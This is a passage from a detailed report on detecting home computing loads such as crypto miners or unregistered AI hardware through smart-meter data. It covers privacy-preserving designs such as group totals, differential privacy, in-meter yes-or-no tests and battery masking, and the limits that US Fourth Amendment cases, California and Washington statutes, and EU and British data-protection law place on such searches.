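A utility could instead keep only the total for a group of homes. This would make it hard to tell when one household makes breakfast, but also hard to detect a computer running in one of the homes. If each home's base load varies independently from night to night with a standard deviation of 60 W, the total for *N* homes has a standard deviation of 60 × √N W. The table shows how much each machine would raise the group's total.

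| Homes in the total | Standard deviation | Rise from a 450 W machine | Rise from a 3.5 kW miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 W | 7.5 standard deviations | 58 |
| 10 | 190 W | 2.4 | 18 |
| 40 | 379 W | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,897 W | 0.2 | 1.8 |

A total for 40 homes would therefore hide the small machine but not the large miner. In practice, the homes' electricity use does not vary independently, because cold weather affects them all, so both machines would be harder to detect than the table suggests. As in the search for stolen power, the total also would not show which home had the miner.

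A meter at the transformer can measure the total use of the homes it serves without collecting any household's readings. If the utility calculates totals from household meters instead, it has to avoid publishing totals for overlapping groups. For example, subtracting the total for 39 homes from the total for those homes plus one more gives the added home's exact use.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy prevents this kind of subtraction by adding random noise to each published result. It limits how much any one household's data can affect the result. Formally, a method M satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ only in one household's data, and any set of possible results R,

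P(M(D) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in R)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, one household's data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. A common way to achieve this is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, whose standard deviation is

√2 × (the most that one household can change the result) ÷ ε

Suppose a utility with a million customers publishes the number of homes its detector flagged, 10,890 in the earlier example. One household can change that count by at most 1, so with ε = 1 the added noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 homes, which leaves the count almost as useful as before.

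If a calculation of the total power of 40 homes caps each home at 10 kW, one household can change the total by up to 10 kW, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 kW. That is four times the power of the 3.5 kW miner, so one noisy total would not reveal the miner. Averaging many totals would reduce the noise, but each release weakens the privacy guarantee. Releasing a total every hour at ε = 1 gives a guarantee of ε = 24 for the full day, which is almost no protection.

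Differential privacy is well suited to estimating how many homes have miners, but not to identifying which homes do. Any result that reliably singled out one home would depend heavily on that home's data, which the definition of differential privacy rules out.

### Analysis inside the home

A meter could also run the detector itself and send the utility only a yes or no. Detection need not get worse, because the detector has the same readings, and it might even improve, because software inside a newer meter could use one-second readings that the radio network cannot carry. The main drawback is that the meter cannot compare the home with its neighbours unless the utility sends it their average.

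*A Lifestyle Monitoring System for Older Adults Living Independently* describes a system that reduces meter data to whether or not someone is using electricity. It does this to protect privacy, but the data still gives caregivers useful information about how a resident usually spends the day. How much the data reveals depends on how often the meter sends it. A meter that reports every half hour sends 17,520 readings a year, enough to show a resident's daily routine, while one that reports monthly sends only 12.

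The question also has to stay fixed. If the utility could keep changing the threshold, it could ask whether a home was using more than 5 kW, then more than 2.5 kW, and so on. Ten such answers about the same moment would narrow a home's power use from somewhere between 0 and 10 kW to within 10 W. Because utilities can update some meters' software remotely, residents would need a way to verify which question was in use.

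### Batteries

Zhang and Mustafa (2026), in *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy*, point out that group totals and differential privacy do not protect against someone who taps the power line. A home battery could, because it changes the power the home draws from the grid. Earlier researchers mostly used batteries to smooth a home's demand, but Zhang and Mustafa trained a controller to add false appliance patterns.

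The controller was tested in simulations with one-minute data and six disaggregation methods it had not encountered in training. With an 8 kWh battery, F1 scores for detecting appliances fell by an average of 79% on British data and 80% on American data. The table shows how the reduction on the British data varied with battery capacity when the energy passing through the battery was limited to 8 kWh a day.

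| Battery capacity | Average reduction in F1 |
|---|---|
| 2 kWh | 33% |
| 4 kWh | 42% |
| 8 kWh | 79% |
| 12 kWh | 83% |

The reduction with the 8 kWh battery also varied, from 32% to 94% across six test days in three British homes. The protection worked less well for groups of small devices sharing a socket circuit. The disaggregation methods were fixed in advance, and one trained on the altered readings might be better at separating out each appliance's use.

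Zhang and Mustafa did not test a steady load. A battery can hide a 450 W machine overnight, as in the earlier example, but it does not reduce the machine's energy use, which would still add up over a month. The 3.5 kW miner uses more than ten times as much energy each day as passed through the battery in the main test, so it would be obvious even in daily totals.

### Finding a large steady load without learning routines

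The most promising design is for the meter to run a fixed test itself and report the result. For example, every two weeks it could report whether the home's hourly average power use was above 2 kW in at least 320 of the previous 336 hours. The 16 spare hours allow for restarts and power cuts.

In a home with a base load of 200 W, a 3.5 kW miner would keep every hour at 3.7 kW or more, so the answer would be yes. Without the miner, the answer would be no whether the residents were at home, at work or on holiday. Even with a base load of 1.9 kW, the answer would normally be no, because eight hours of sleep a night amount to 112 hours below the threshold. The answer therefore reveals almost nothing about residents' routines. An oxygen concentrator drawing a few hundred watts would not trigger a yes by itself either.

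The test would miss many other machines. A 450 W computer draws far too little power to be detected. Even an Antminer S9 drawing 1,590 W, as Wheeler and colleagues measured, would bring the same home to only about 1.8 kW. The test would also miss a miner that runs only at night or bypasses the meter, and solar panels could hide one during the day.

False alarms are harder to predict. Electric heating could cause them in a long cold spell. The home in the earlier example, which needs 150 W of heat for each degree below 16 °C, would exceed 2 kW whenever it was colder than 4 °C outside. The utility should therefore use the test only in mild weather. Even then, a heated pool or a large collection of electronics could cause a false alarm.

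In the Bay Area data, 1.3% of homes had a base load of at least 1 kW. The share above 2 kW must be smaller, and the log-normal curve fitted to that data puts it at about 0.01%. But the curve underestimated the share above 1 kW by a factor of three, so the true share above 2 kW could be much higher. The table shows how this uncertainty affects a search of a million homes, assuming that 1,000 have a rig large enough to detect and the test finds 90% of those rigs.

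| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1.3% | 900 | 12,987 | 6.5% |

A utility could narrow this range before identifying anyone by running a pilot in which the meters report only a differentially private count of yes answers. If 0.1% or fewer of the homes produced a yes, the false-positive rate could not be higher than that share. A higher count might include real miners, so the utility would have to visit some of the homes to learn which answers were false positives.

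The design also protects residents only if the utility stops collecting their interval data. Many utilities use that data to charge different prices at different times of day, but the meter could also add up the electricity used at each price. A tariff with three prices would then need three totals a month instead of the 1,440 readings a half-hourly meter sends.

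## What American law allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits what the government can search, and state laws limit what utilities can disclose. Courts have rarely applied either to smart meters. Whether a search for computing would be lawful depends on who carries it out, which readings they use and who receives the results.

### When reading a meter is a search

The Fourth Amendment prohibits "unreasonable searches and seizures" by the government. A court decides whether the government carried out a search and, if so, whether the search was reasonable.

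Under the usual test, from *Katz v. United States* (1967), the government carries out a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Police can look at a house from the street without searching it, but the Supreme Court held in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that measuring the house's heat with a thermal camera is a search.

Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to expect they will find such evidence. The warrant must also describe exactly what they may search, a requirement called particularity. If the search has another purpose, such as running an electricity grid, a court may instead weigh the intrusion against the public benefit and accept the search without a warrant.

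### The Naperville decision

The leading case on smart meters is *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), in which the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a city-owned utility in Illinois. Naperville replaced its old meters with ones that recorded electricity use every 15 minutes, and it kept the readings for up to three years. Over three years, such a meter takes about 105,000 readings per home, compared with 36 from a meter read once a month. Residents could ask for a meter with its radio disabled, but it recorded the same data.

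A residents' group argued that the readings revealed when people were at home, when they slept and ate, and which appliances they used. The court agreed that collecting them was a search. It considered the meter data at least as revealing as the output of a thermal camera, which shows only that something in a house is giving off heat.

However, the court held that the search was reasonable. The utility's employees collected and reviewed the data with no intention of prosecuting anyone, and they did not have to enter the home. The city had promised not to give the data to police without a warrant or court order. There was also little risk that the readings would lead to criminal charges, since "using too much electricity is not yet a crime in Naperville". The court weighed the privacy intrusion against the benefits of faster repairs after power cuts, prices that vary by time of day, and fewer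 visits to read meters.

The court warned that its conclusion might change if a city collected readings more often, or if police or other officials could get them more easily. To detect computing, software inside the meter might analyse one-second readings, which are 900 times as frequent as Naperville's, although a court might care more about what data left the meter. A utility that gave police a list of suspicious homes would remove the separation between utility and police that the court relied on.

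The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The judges added that Naperville could have avoided the dispute by letting residents refuse a smart meter.

### Criticisms of the decision

The law professor Orin Kerr criticised the decision the day after it came out, in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* (2018). The court had no evidence of what Naperville's meters revealed. At that stage of the case, it had to treat as true the residents' allegations, which relied on academic papers. Kerr found it odd that the judges did not emphasise this and wrote as if the papers' findings applied to every home.

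The research on disaggregation supports part of this criticism, because readings every 15 or 30 minutes are much better at showing when a home is empty than at identifying appliances. The court also thought police could identify grow lights more confidently from the readings than from a thermal camera. Sacramento's analysts had hourly readings and still flagged homes where nobody grew cannabis. But the court did not need the readings to be that accurate, because a thermal image is also crude.

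Kerr also argues that the utility recorded only its own side of a transaction, which was how much electricity it delivered. The Fourth Amendment does not stop an undercover agent from reporting what someone tells him, and a city that sells electricity seems to be in a similar position. The court answered that residents had no real choice, because they could not have electricity without the meter.

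That answer is incomplete, since customers could not avoid the old monthly meters either. The difference is that smart meters record more detail, so the decision depends heavily on how much 15-minute readings reveal, and the court had no evidence on that question.

Another criticism, from Kerr, is that the protection could disappear once smart meters become common enough. Under *Kyllo*, using a device to learn about the inside of a home may not be a search if the device is in "general public use", and the court found that smart meters had not yet reached that point. By the end of 2023, 77% of American residential meters were advanced meters. However, the court described this exception as covering technology that the public routinely uses. Residents have smart meters but don't use them to observe other people's homes, so a court could reasonably decide that the exception still does not apply.

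### Records that a company holds

When police get readings from a utility, the government may rely on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In *United States v. McIntyre* (2011), the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for police who obtained traditional meter readings from a utility without a warrant. The Seventh Circuit considered *McIntyre* irrelevant to Naperville, where residents challenged the collection of the data, not a later handover to police. It also doubted that the doctrine extended to smart meters.

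The Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police carried out a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's phone-location records from a wireless company. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), it extended this to two hours of data. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police got a warrant requiring Google to provide location data for every phone that had been within 150 metres of the building around that time. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that users had chosen to share it. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three, although one of the six would have used a test based on property instead of privacy.

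Several of the Court's reasons for protecting location records in *Carpenter* also apply to meter readings. Location records cover everyone, including people whom nobody suspects, and they let police look back in time. People can't realistically avoid creating either kind of record, because phones and electricity are both necessary for modern life. The records in *Carpenter* contained an average of 101 locations a day, close to the 96 readings a day from a 15-minute meter. Location records were protected even though nine in ten Americans own a smartphone, so meter readings are less likely to lose protection because smart meters become common.

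But *Chatrie* is about location, and a utility could argue that energy readings are closer to the bank records in *Miller*, because it has to measure electricity to bill for it. The Court also stressed that people use Google's location history as a personal journal, which few customers do with their meter readings. This difference is probably not decisive, since the Court also protected the wireless records in *Carpenter*, which most people don't know exist.

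WilmerHale, a law firm that filed a brief in the case supporting neither side, notes in *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) that *Smith* and *Miller* remain good law. It predicts that courts will be more likely to protect company records the more those records reveal about a person's activities. If so, courts would be more likely to protect interval data than monthly totals. Justice Alito warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning might extend to Amazon purchases and payment records.

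Lower courts have started to apply the ruling to other kinds of data. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling*, reports that a federal judge relied on it in October 2026 to exclude evidence from a search of stored licence-plate records, describing such searches as "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice". The decision does not bind other courts, and most earlier rulings had allowed police to search licence-plate records without a warrant. In 2025, before *Chatrie*, however, Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, according to Fallon, a lawyer who has written about both cases.

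### The Sacramento ruling

The lawsuit over Sacramento's search for cannabis growers depended mainly on state law. Section 8381 of California's Public Utilities Code requires publicly owned utilities such as SMUD to keep customers' electricity data confidential. The state's public-records law has an exception for police requests about an "ongoing investigation", and SMUD argued that the exception covered the lists it gave police. According to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), no court had interpreted either provision before.

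The court rejected SMUD's argument in an order of 20 November 2025, which EFF has published. Police had regularly asked for the heavy users in whole zip codes, without a report or other evidence that a crime had occurred there. The request form, which SMUD had written, already had the claim of an ongoing investigation printed on it. SMUD knew that police had only a general interest in enforcing cannabis laws. In the court's view, looking through everyone's records in the hope of finding a crime was not an investigation.

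SMUD also argued that it owned the data, that customers had consented, and that it had a free-speech right to search the readings. The court did not accept these arguments either.

The residents also claimed that the search violated the California constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. The Sacramento County Superior Court rejected this claim, holding that the monthly totals the police received reveal nothing about a resident's habits. EFF argues that the main problem, which the court missed, is that SMUD searched hourly readings for the police and then told them what it had found.

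The judgment of 8 January 2026 made the order final. It denied the claims against the city and its police chief and found that an Asian American community group had no standing to sue, leaving two residents as the successful parties. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), issued the same day, orders SMUD to stop giving police customer information by zip code under this exception unless there is an ongoing investigation. It does not stop police from asking for such lists.

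The writ does not prevent SMUD from answering a request about one address in a real investigation, and it does not mention lists organised in some other way, such as by transformer. The court's reasoning would probably apply to those lists too if police had no particular crime in mind. The judgment came from a trial court, so it does not bind other California courts, but it gives other public utilities good reason to refuse similar requests.

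SMUD said it would "happily comply". Neither the fee motion of March 2026 nor EFF's page about the case mentions an appeal.

The case also shows how hard such searches are to challenge. SMUD's search had continued for about a decade. According to EFF, SMUD had not kept much of what it sent to police, so the residents' lawyers had to subpoena other local agencies. The lawyers obtained nearly 100,000 pages, spent 2,192 hours on the case and asked for about $2.1 million in fees.

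### The readings that courts protect least

The two decisions agree that detailed readings deserve more protection than monthly totals. This is a problem for anyone looking for computers, because monthly totals are the least useful readings for finding them.

| Information | What it shows about a 450 W computer | Constitutional protection |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly total | The average home's use rises from 864 to 1,188 kWh, which many homes exceed anyway | None, according to the Sacramento court |
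| 15-minute readings | Night-time use rises by 7.5 times its usual variation, in the earlier example | Collection by a city is a search, according to the Seventh Circuit |
| A list of homes chosen from interval data | Which homes have an unexplained steady load | Unsettled |

An agency could try to avoid the problem by having the utility analyse the interval data and disclose only the addresses it flagged. SMUD did much the same when it checked hourly readings for the pattern of grow lights. If a court considers only what police receive, the police can benefit from the detailed readings without asking for them.

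There are good reasons to doubt that courts will always accept this. The thermal image in *Kyllo* was also crude, and the Supreme Court refused to exempt what police learn by inference. In *Chatrie*, the Court repeated that whether something is a search does not depend on what police find. That ruling came seven months after the Sacramento order and concerned the federal constitution, while the Sacramento claim relied on California's. However, utilities have recorded monthly totals for generations, so a court may still conclude that a total reveals nothing new about the home. That argument is much weaker if the utility chose the address by examining hourly readings.

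The fixed yes-or-no test described in the previous section would have a milder form of the same problem, because the meter has to analyse a home's hourly use to produce the answer. The test's narrowness might help more to show that a search was reasonable than to show that no search occurred.

### Private utilities and state laws

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it does not normally apply to a private company that analyses its own records. But the company may count as the government's agent if it carries out a search at the request of the police. The amendment may therefore apply to a private utility that looks for miners because police asked it to, though it would not normally apply to one that looks for overloaded transformers.

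Customers of private utilities depend mainly on state law, which varies. In California, section 8380 of the same code sets a separate confidentiality rule for private electricity companies. Washington State's public-records law covers public utilities. It requires police to state in writing that they suspect a particular person of a crime, and they must also reasonably believe that the records could help show whether the suspicion is true. A request for the records of every heavy user in a zip code could not meet that test because it names no particular person.

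State constitutions can also provide more protection than the federal one. The Illinois constitution prohibits "invasions of privacy" as well as unreasonable searches. The Seventh Circuit said smart meters might well violate the ban on invasions of privacy, but it did not decide the question because it would have applied the same reasonableness test as under the federal constitution and reached the same result.

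### A utility searching for itself

A utility has the strongest legal position when it looks for computing loads to protect its own equipment. If the utility is a private company, the Fourth Amendment probably does not apply. If a city owns the utility, this purpose is close to those the Seventh Circuit accepted, particularly keeping the grid stable. California's section 8381 mainly governs disclosure, so it is not an obvious obstacle to a public utility's own analysis.

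The purpose of the search would still matter. An engineer who finds a 3.5 kW load on an overloaded transformer can contact the customer and upgrade the connection. If a city utility searches for stolen power, its findings could lead to prosecution, which weakens one of the court's reasons for accepting Naperville's program. The utility could reduce this risk by comparing the power each transformer supplies with the total recorded by its customers' meters before examining any household's habits.

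Sharing the results would be riskier still. Naperville's program was reasonable partly because the city promised to require a warrant or court order before sharing data. In Sacramento, the lists helped the city penalize owners of homes where cannabis was grown. EFF reports that the city imposed nearly $100 million in fines in about two years, more than 85% of it on owners of Asian descent.

### Police asking about one address

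Police who suspect someone of stealing electricity to run miners might ask the utility for records from that person's address. This request is much easier to justify than the Sacramento lists because it concerns a suspected crime and a particular place. In California, SMUD could probably provide the records under the exception for an ongoing investigation. In Washington, police would have to put their suspicion in writing.

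Under the federal constitution, whether police need a warrant for meter data may depend on which data they request. *McIntyre* supports access to traditional readings without a warrant. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the same applies to interval data, but after *Chatrie* it is safer for police to get a warrant.

A warrant requires evidence of a crime, and owning a powerful computer is not a crime. High electricity use might support other evidence, such as a cable that bypasses the meter, but it would be weak evidence by itself. In the earlier example of a search of meter data with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, only 8.3% of the flagged homes had a mining rig. Courts do not define probable cause as a percentage, but it would be hard to justify searching a home with an 8.3% chance of containing a rig, particularly when the rig may be legal.

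Permission to see the readings also does not give police the right to enter the home. Alfonso Nguyen, one of the successful residents in the Sacramento case, says deputies came to his house twice. By his account, published by EFF, he refused to let them in without a warrant the first time, and one of them pushed open the door and moved his wheelchair aside to search the house.

Even if police break these rules, a court may let prosecutors use the evidence. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but allowed the location data because officers had reasonably relied on the warrant. The Supreme Court left that question for the appeals court to reconsider.

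### An agency asking for every home with a steady load

An agency looking for hidden AI training might ask utilities for every home with a large, steady load. This search has the weakest legal basis of the three. In California, a public utility that supplied the list would face the same objection as SMUD, because the agency would be looking through everyone's records without evidence of a particular crime. Congress could override section 8381, a state law, by requiring utilities to disclose the data, but it could not override the Fourth Amendment.

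*Chatrie* does not settle whether a judge could approve the request. The Supreme Court held that obtaining the phone data was a search, but left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was specific enough and had probable cause at every step. Police in that case knew when and where a robbery had taken place. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users. They narrowed the group to nine users and then to three, whom they asked Google to name. Two justices would have held the later steps unlawful, partly because officers could ask for more data without going back to a judge.

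A request for steady loads would be much broader. With a 1% false-positive rate, a search of SMUD's 650,000 customers would wrongly flag about 6,500 homes, and there would be no known crime to narrow the search to a place or an hour. Cushing's *3rd party doctrine* reports that federal judges in Mississippi have twice rejected warrants for data on all phones connected to particular cell towers, because the warrants were not specific enough. A warrant covering every home in a city would be harder to defend.

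The agency's best argument would be that it was enforcing a safety rule, not investigating crimes. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that housing inspectors need a warrant to enter a home without the resident's consent. But it also allowed warrants for inspecting a whole area, based on factors such as the age of the buildings, without suspicion of a particular home. If Congress required people to register large computing clusters, an agency might seek a similar warrant for meter data. The agency would have to explain why it was reasonable to search household meter data when few homes are likely to contain such a cluster. Its argument would also be weaker if failing to register were a crime.

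The agency would have fewer legal problems if it asked only how many homes had such a load. A count without names or addresses, protected by random noise as described in the previous section, would not expose any household to an inspection. If the count suggested a problem in one area, the agency would still need other evidence before asking about a particular address.

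## What European and British law allows

European Union law limits searches of meter data by companies as well as public bodies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers nearly every use of personal data by either. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on searching meter data for signs of home computing, so much of this section applies general rules to a new case.

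### Why interval data is personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 12/2011 on smart metering* (2011) explains why meter readings qualify. (The Working Party was a group of national data-protection authorities, since replaced by the European Data Protection Board.) A meter's number is linked to the person responsible for the account, and the supplier uses the readings to make decisions about that person, such as how much to charge. Even without the number, the pattern of electricity use may identify the home.

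The opinion was not binding and interpreted an older law, but later legislation supports it. Article 23 of the electricity directive (European Union, 2024, consolidated text) applies the GDPR to personal data handled under the directive. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1162* (European Commission, 2023), which sets the procedures for access to meter data, gives meter numbers as an example of personal data.

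In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The ruling could help a university testing a detector on readings without names, but it does not help a utility that needs to know which address to inspect.

### The legal basis

Anyone who uses personal data needs one of six legal bases. The Working Party considered all of them relevant to smart meters except the one that covers threats to someone's life.

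| Legal basis | Could it support a search for computing? |
|---|---|
| Consent | Yes, for volunteers, who can withdraw at any time |
| Contract | Probably not, because supplying and billing electricity does not require it |
| Legal obligation | Only if a law orders the search |
| Public task | Possibly, for a network operator protecting its equipment |
| Legitimate interests | Possibly, for a private company whose interest outweighs the residents' |

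The contract basis is narrow. In the Working Party's example, a supplier whose contract only requires a quarterly bill cannot use that contract to justify more frequent readings.

A network operator, which runs the local wires, has a better case for doing this. Article 31 of the electricity directive makes it responsible for a secure and reliable network, and finding the home that overloads a transformer helps it do that. National law would still have to define the task clearly. A private company that relies on legitimate interests must let residents object, and must stop if they do unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

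### Reusing readings collected for billing

Even with a legal basis, the purpose limitation rule lets the company reuse readings it collected for something else only if the new purpose is compatible with the original one, unless residents consent or a necessary and proportionate law allows the new use. To judge compatibility, the company has to consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the people concerned, and any safeguards.

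Looking for overloaded connections is fairly close to running an electricity supply, and it usually leads to a visit from an electrician. A company would almost certainly need a specific law to look for unregistered AI chips, because that search is unrelated to billing and could lead to a fine.

The Working Party accepted that detailed readings might reveal illegal activity, but warned that this possibility "does not automatically legitimise wide scale processing". Data about suspected offences also has extra protection, now under Article 10 of the GDPR. A company can process such data only under official control or where the law authorises it with suitable safeguards. This rule would probably cover a supplier's list of suspected electricity thieves, but not a list of overloaded connections.

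Health data has similar protection. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data counts as sensitive if it indirectly reveals a sensitive fact. Excluding homes with oxygen concentrators to avoid false alarms would mean inferring that someone there was ill, which would require explicit consent or another exception.

### Data minimisation and the impact assessment

Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. A network operator could therefore start with the total for each transformer and examine individual homes only where the equipment is overloaded.

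An operator could also keep much less data about each home. A 15-minute meter produces 2,880 readings in 30 days. The test for a lasting step in base load needs only one figure a night, or 30 in all, plus a few numbers describing the home's usual base load and how it varies with the weather. The operator would have trouble justifying the storage of all 2,880 readings for this test.

The GDPR also requires accuracy, including in how a database labels flagged homes. "Unexplained steady load" would be accurate, but labelling every one "mining" would repeat the mistake of Sacramento's "growing" lists.

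Before starting, the operator would have to assess the risks to residents. The GDPR requires an impact assessment for any processing likely to create a high risk, including systematic, automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them. A search of a million homes would almost certainly require one. For smart metering, the EDPS (2012), which supervises the EU institutions' own data use, had already described a Commission plan for a standard assessment template.

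A useful assessment would estimate how many households would be wrongly flagged and describe what would happen to them. Few detectors have a measured false-positive rate, so an honest estimate would be difficult. If the risk remained high despite the safeguards, the operator would have to consult the data-protection authority before processing the data.

### Automated decisions and the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Disconnecting a home because a detector flagged it would be such a decision. It would require a law that authorizes it and includes safeguards, the resident's explicit consent, or proof that the contract made it necessary.

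Having a person make the final decision does not always take a system outside Article 22. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a detector's score could fall under Article 22 if officials nearly always fined the homes it flagged. If an inspector instead looks for the equipment and can clear the household, the inspector is making the decision.

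The EU's AI Act bans systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. A detector that estimates whether a machine is running now would probably fall outside the ban, because it makes no prediction about a person. But the ban could apply if police combined meter data with residents' ethnicity or income to rank who was likely to steal electricity. The Act allows systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, such as a cable that bypasses the meter.

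A simple threshold written by an engineer may not count as AI, but the GDPR would still apply to it. The simplification of the AI Act that lawmakers approved in June 2026 kept the Act's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

### When the police-data directive applies

Directive 2016/680 applies instead of the GDPR when police, or another body with legal powers to fight crime, process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute offences. The GDPR therefore governs a supplier's decision to give meter readings to police, and national laws based on the directive govern what police do with them.

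An agency that enforces registration of AI chips could fall under either the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive. The GDPR probably applies if the agency imposes administrative penalties, and the directive probably applies if failing to register is a crime that the agency has powers to investigate. The Court of Justice made a similar distinction in a 2022 case in which Latvia's tax authority had demanded data on everyone who had advertised cars on a website. The court applied the GDPR because the authority was collecting the data for tax purposes and not to investigate crimes.

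The directive is more flexible than the GDPR in some ways. Police do not need consent, and they can limit what they tell suspects. But they may process personal data only when necessary for a task set out in law, and they must distinguish suspects from other people as far as possible. A list of every home with a steady load makes that distinction hard, because most people on it would be neither suspects nor witnesses.

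The directive does not itself entitle police to a supplier's records; their access depends on national law. In a 2024 case about a seized phone, the Court of Justice required a court or independent authority to approve police access to the phone's data in advance, except in urgent cases. Meter readings reveal less than a phone does, but the court's concern about detailed pictures of private life could extend to them.

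### The electricity rules

The electricity directive mainly gives customers access to detailed readings. Article 19 requires governments to roll out smart meters, subject to a cost-benefit test, and Article 21 lets customers request one where there is no general rollout. Under Article 20, new systems must offer customers near-real-time readings free of charge. Older systems that do not meet the requirements must be taken out of use by July 2031. Article 20 also requires that customers be told about the collection of their personal data when they get the meter.

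Articles 23 and 24 let other companies get a customer's data if they are "eligible parties", which the Commission's regulation defines as organisations that offer energy services to customers. A police force or AI regulator does not offer these services, so it does not qualify. The customer's permission must relate to a specific service, so permission for advice on saving energy would not cover a search for computers.

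The regulation's introduction also says countries may require companies to share certain metering data for "legitimate public purposes", and mentions environmental and statistical authorities. This does not create a right to household data for enforcement, and the company holding the data must still confirm that the recipient has the customer's permission or another legal basis.

Customers can ask for a free log of who obtained their data. Such a log would be useful, since Sacramento's residents had to subpoena local agencies to learn what the utility had disclosed. But the regulation requires the log to record access by customers and eligible parties, so it might not show a search the network operator ran on its own database or a disclosure to police.

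The ePrivacy Directive also affects analysis inside the meter, because the Commission's regulation treats smart meters as terminal equipment, like phones. Article 5(3) generally requires consent to store information on such equipment or read information from it, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. Software in the meter that searches for computing and reports only a yes or no would probably need consent or a national law creating an exception. This design reveals the least about residents, but it could need more legal preparation than a search of readings the operator already holds.

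### France and Ireland

French suppliers may ask the network operator for daily and half-hourly data only after the customer consents. The data-protection authority, CNIL (2020), explained this rule when it ordered EDF and Engie to change their practices. It objected to how the two companies obtained consent and how long they kept the data, and gave them three months to comply, according to *GDPR and Linky meters* (Marolleau, 2020). EDF was keeping daily and half-hourly data for five years after a contract ended, according to a parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale.

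The French data protection regulator, CNIL, found that the consent EDF obtained for half-hourly readings was neither specific nor sufficiently informed (*Compteurs communicants LINKY*, 2021). CNIL closed the case after EDF redesigned its form. EDF now collects only monthly data if a customer ticks no box (CNIL closing decision, 2021). In an earlier case, Direct Energie had asked customers to agree to the new meter and the detailed readings together. CNIL did not consider this free and informed consent, according to the law firm CMS (*Les compteurs Linky*).

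A French supplier could therefore run a night-time search only on customers who had agreed to detailed readings, though they agreed for a different purpose. For other customers it would have only monthly totals, from which most home computers can't be detected.

In Ireland, by contrast, the network operator, ESB Networks, began moving half-hourly data from every smart meter into a central database in October 2022, whether or not customers consented. McGarr (2022) reports in *How Smart Is Your Meter?* that the operator had promised to collect one total a day unless a customer's tariff needed more, and calls the result an "unprecedented live surveillance database" of the country's homes. The GDPR does not always require consent, so an operator can defend such collection if national law gives it a task that needs the data. A search for home computing in Ireland could use readings already collected,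 but it would still have to pass the purpose-limitation test.

How long data may be kept also depends on the purpose. The Working Party thought 13 months might be acceptable for comparing one year's use with the next, but only for customers who wanted that service. An annex to the electricity directive requires that customers with smart meters have access to detailed data for at least the previous two years. That history would help a detector estimate a home's usual base load, but keeping it for the customer does not automatically allow a company to search it for signs of computing.

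### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive. Under one proposal, data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council, which represents the member states, rejected this change in the position it announced in October 2026. An early Council draft had also dropped the proposed changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

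The European Parliament must agree on a position before final negotiations can begin. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that a split in the largest party group had paused the Parliament's talks. The existing GDPR therefore still applies.

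Even the Commission's definition would have changed little for a utility that knows each meter's address. The Council's position would also allow access to a device without consent in more cases, such as to provide a service or keep the device secure, but a search for mining rigs doesn't easily fit either of these.

### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a private company that needs personal data to detect or prevent crime no longer has to weigh its interest against the individual's. The Act also allows automated decisions in more cases, as long as people can challenge them and get a human to intervene.

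The tighter limits on half-hourly data come from the licences of suppliers and network operators, which the regulator Ofgem enforces. Originally, a supplier could collect monthly readings without asking, daily readings unless the resident objected, and half-hourly readings only with consent. Ofgem changed these rules for settlement, the process of working out how much electricity each supplier's customers used in each half-hour.

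| Who wants half-hourly data | Main condition | What the resident can do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, for settlement and forecasting | Allowed by default under newer contracts | Opt out, so that the supplier gets daily readings |
| Supplier, for marketing or other optional services | Consent | Refuse or withdraw |
| Network operator | A privacy plan approved by Ofgem, which normally involves combining homes' data | No consent needed, but general data-protection rights apply |
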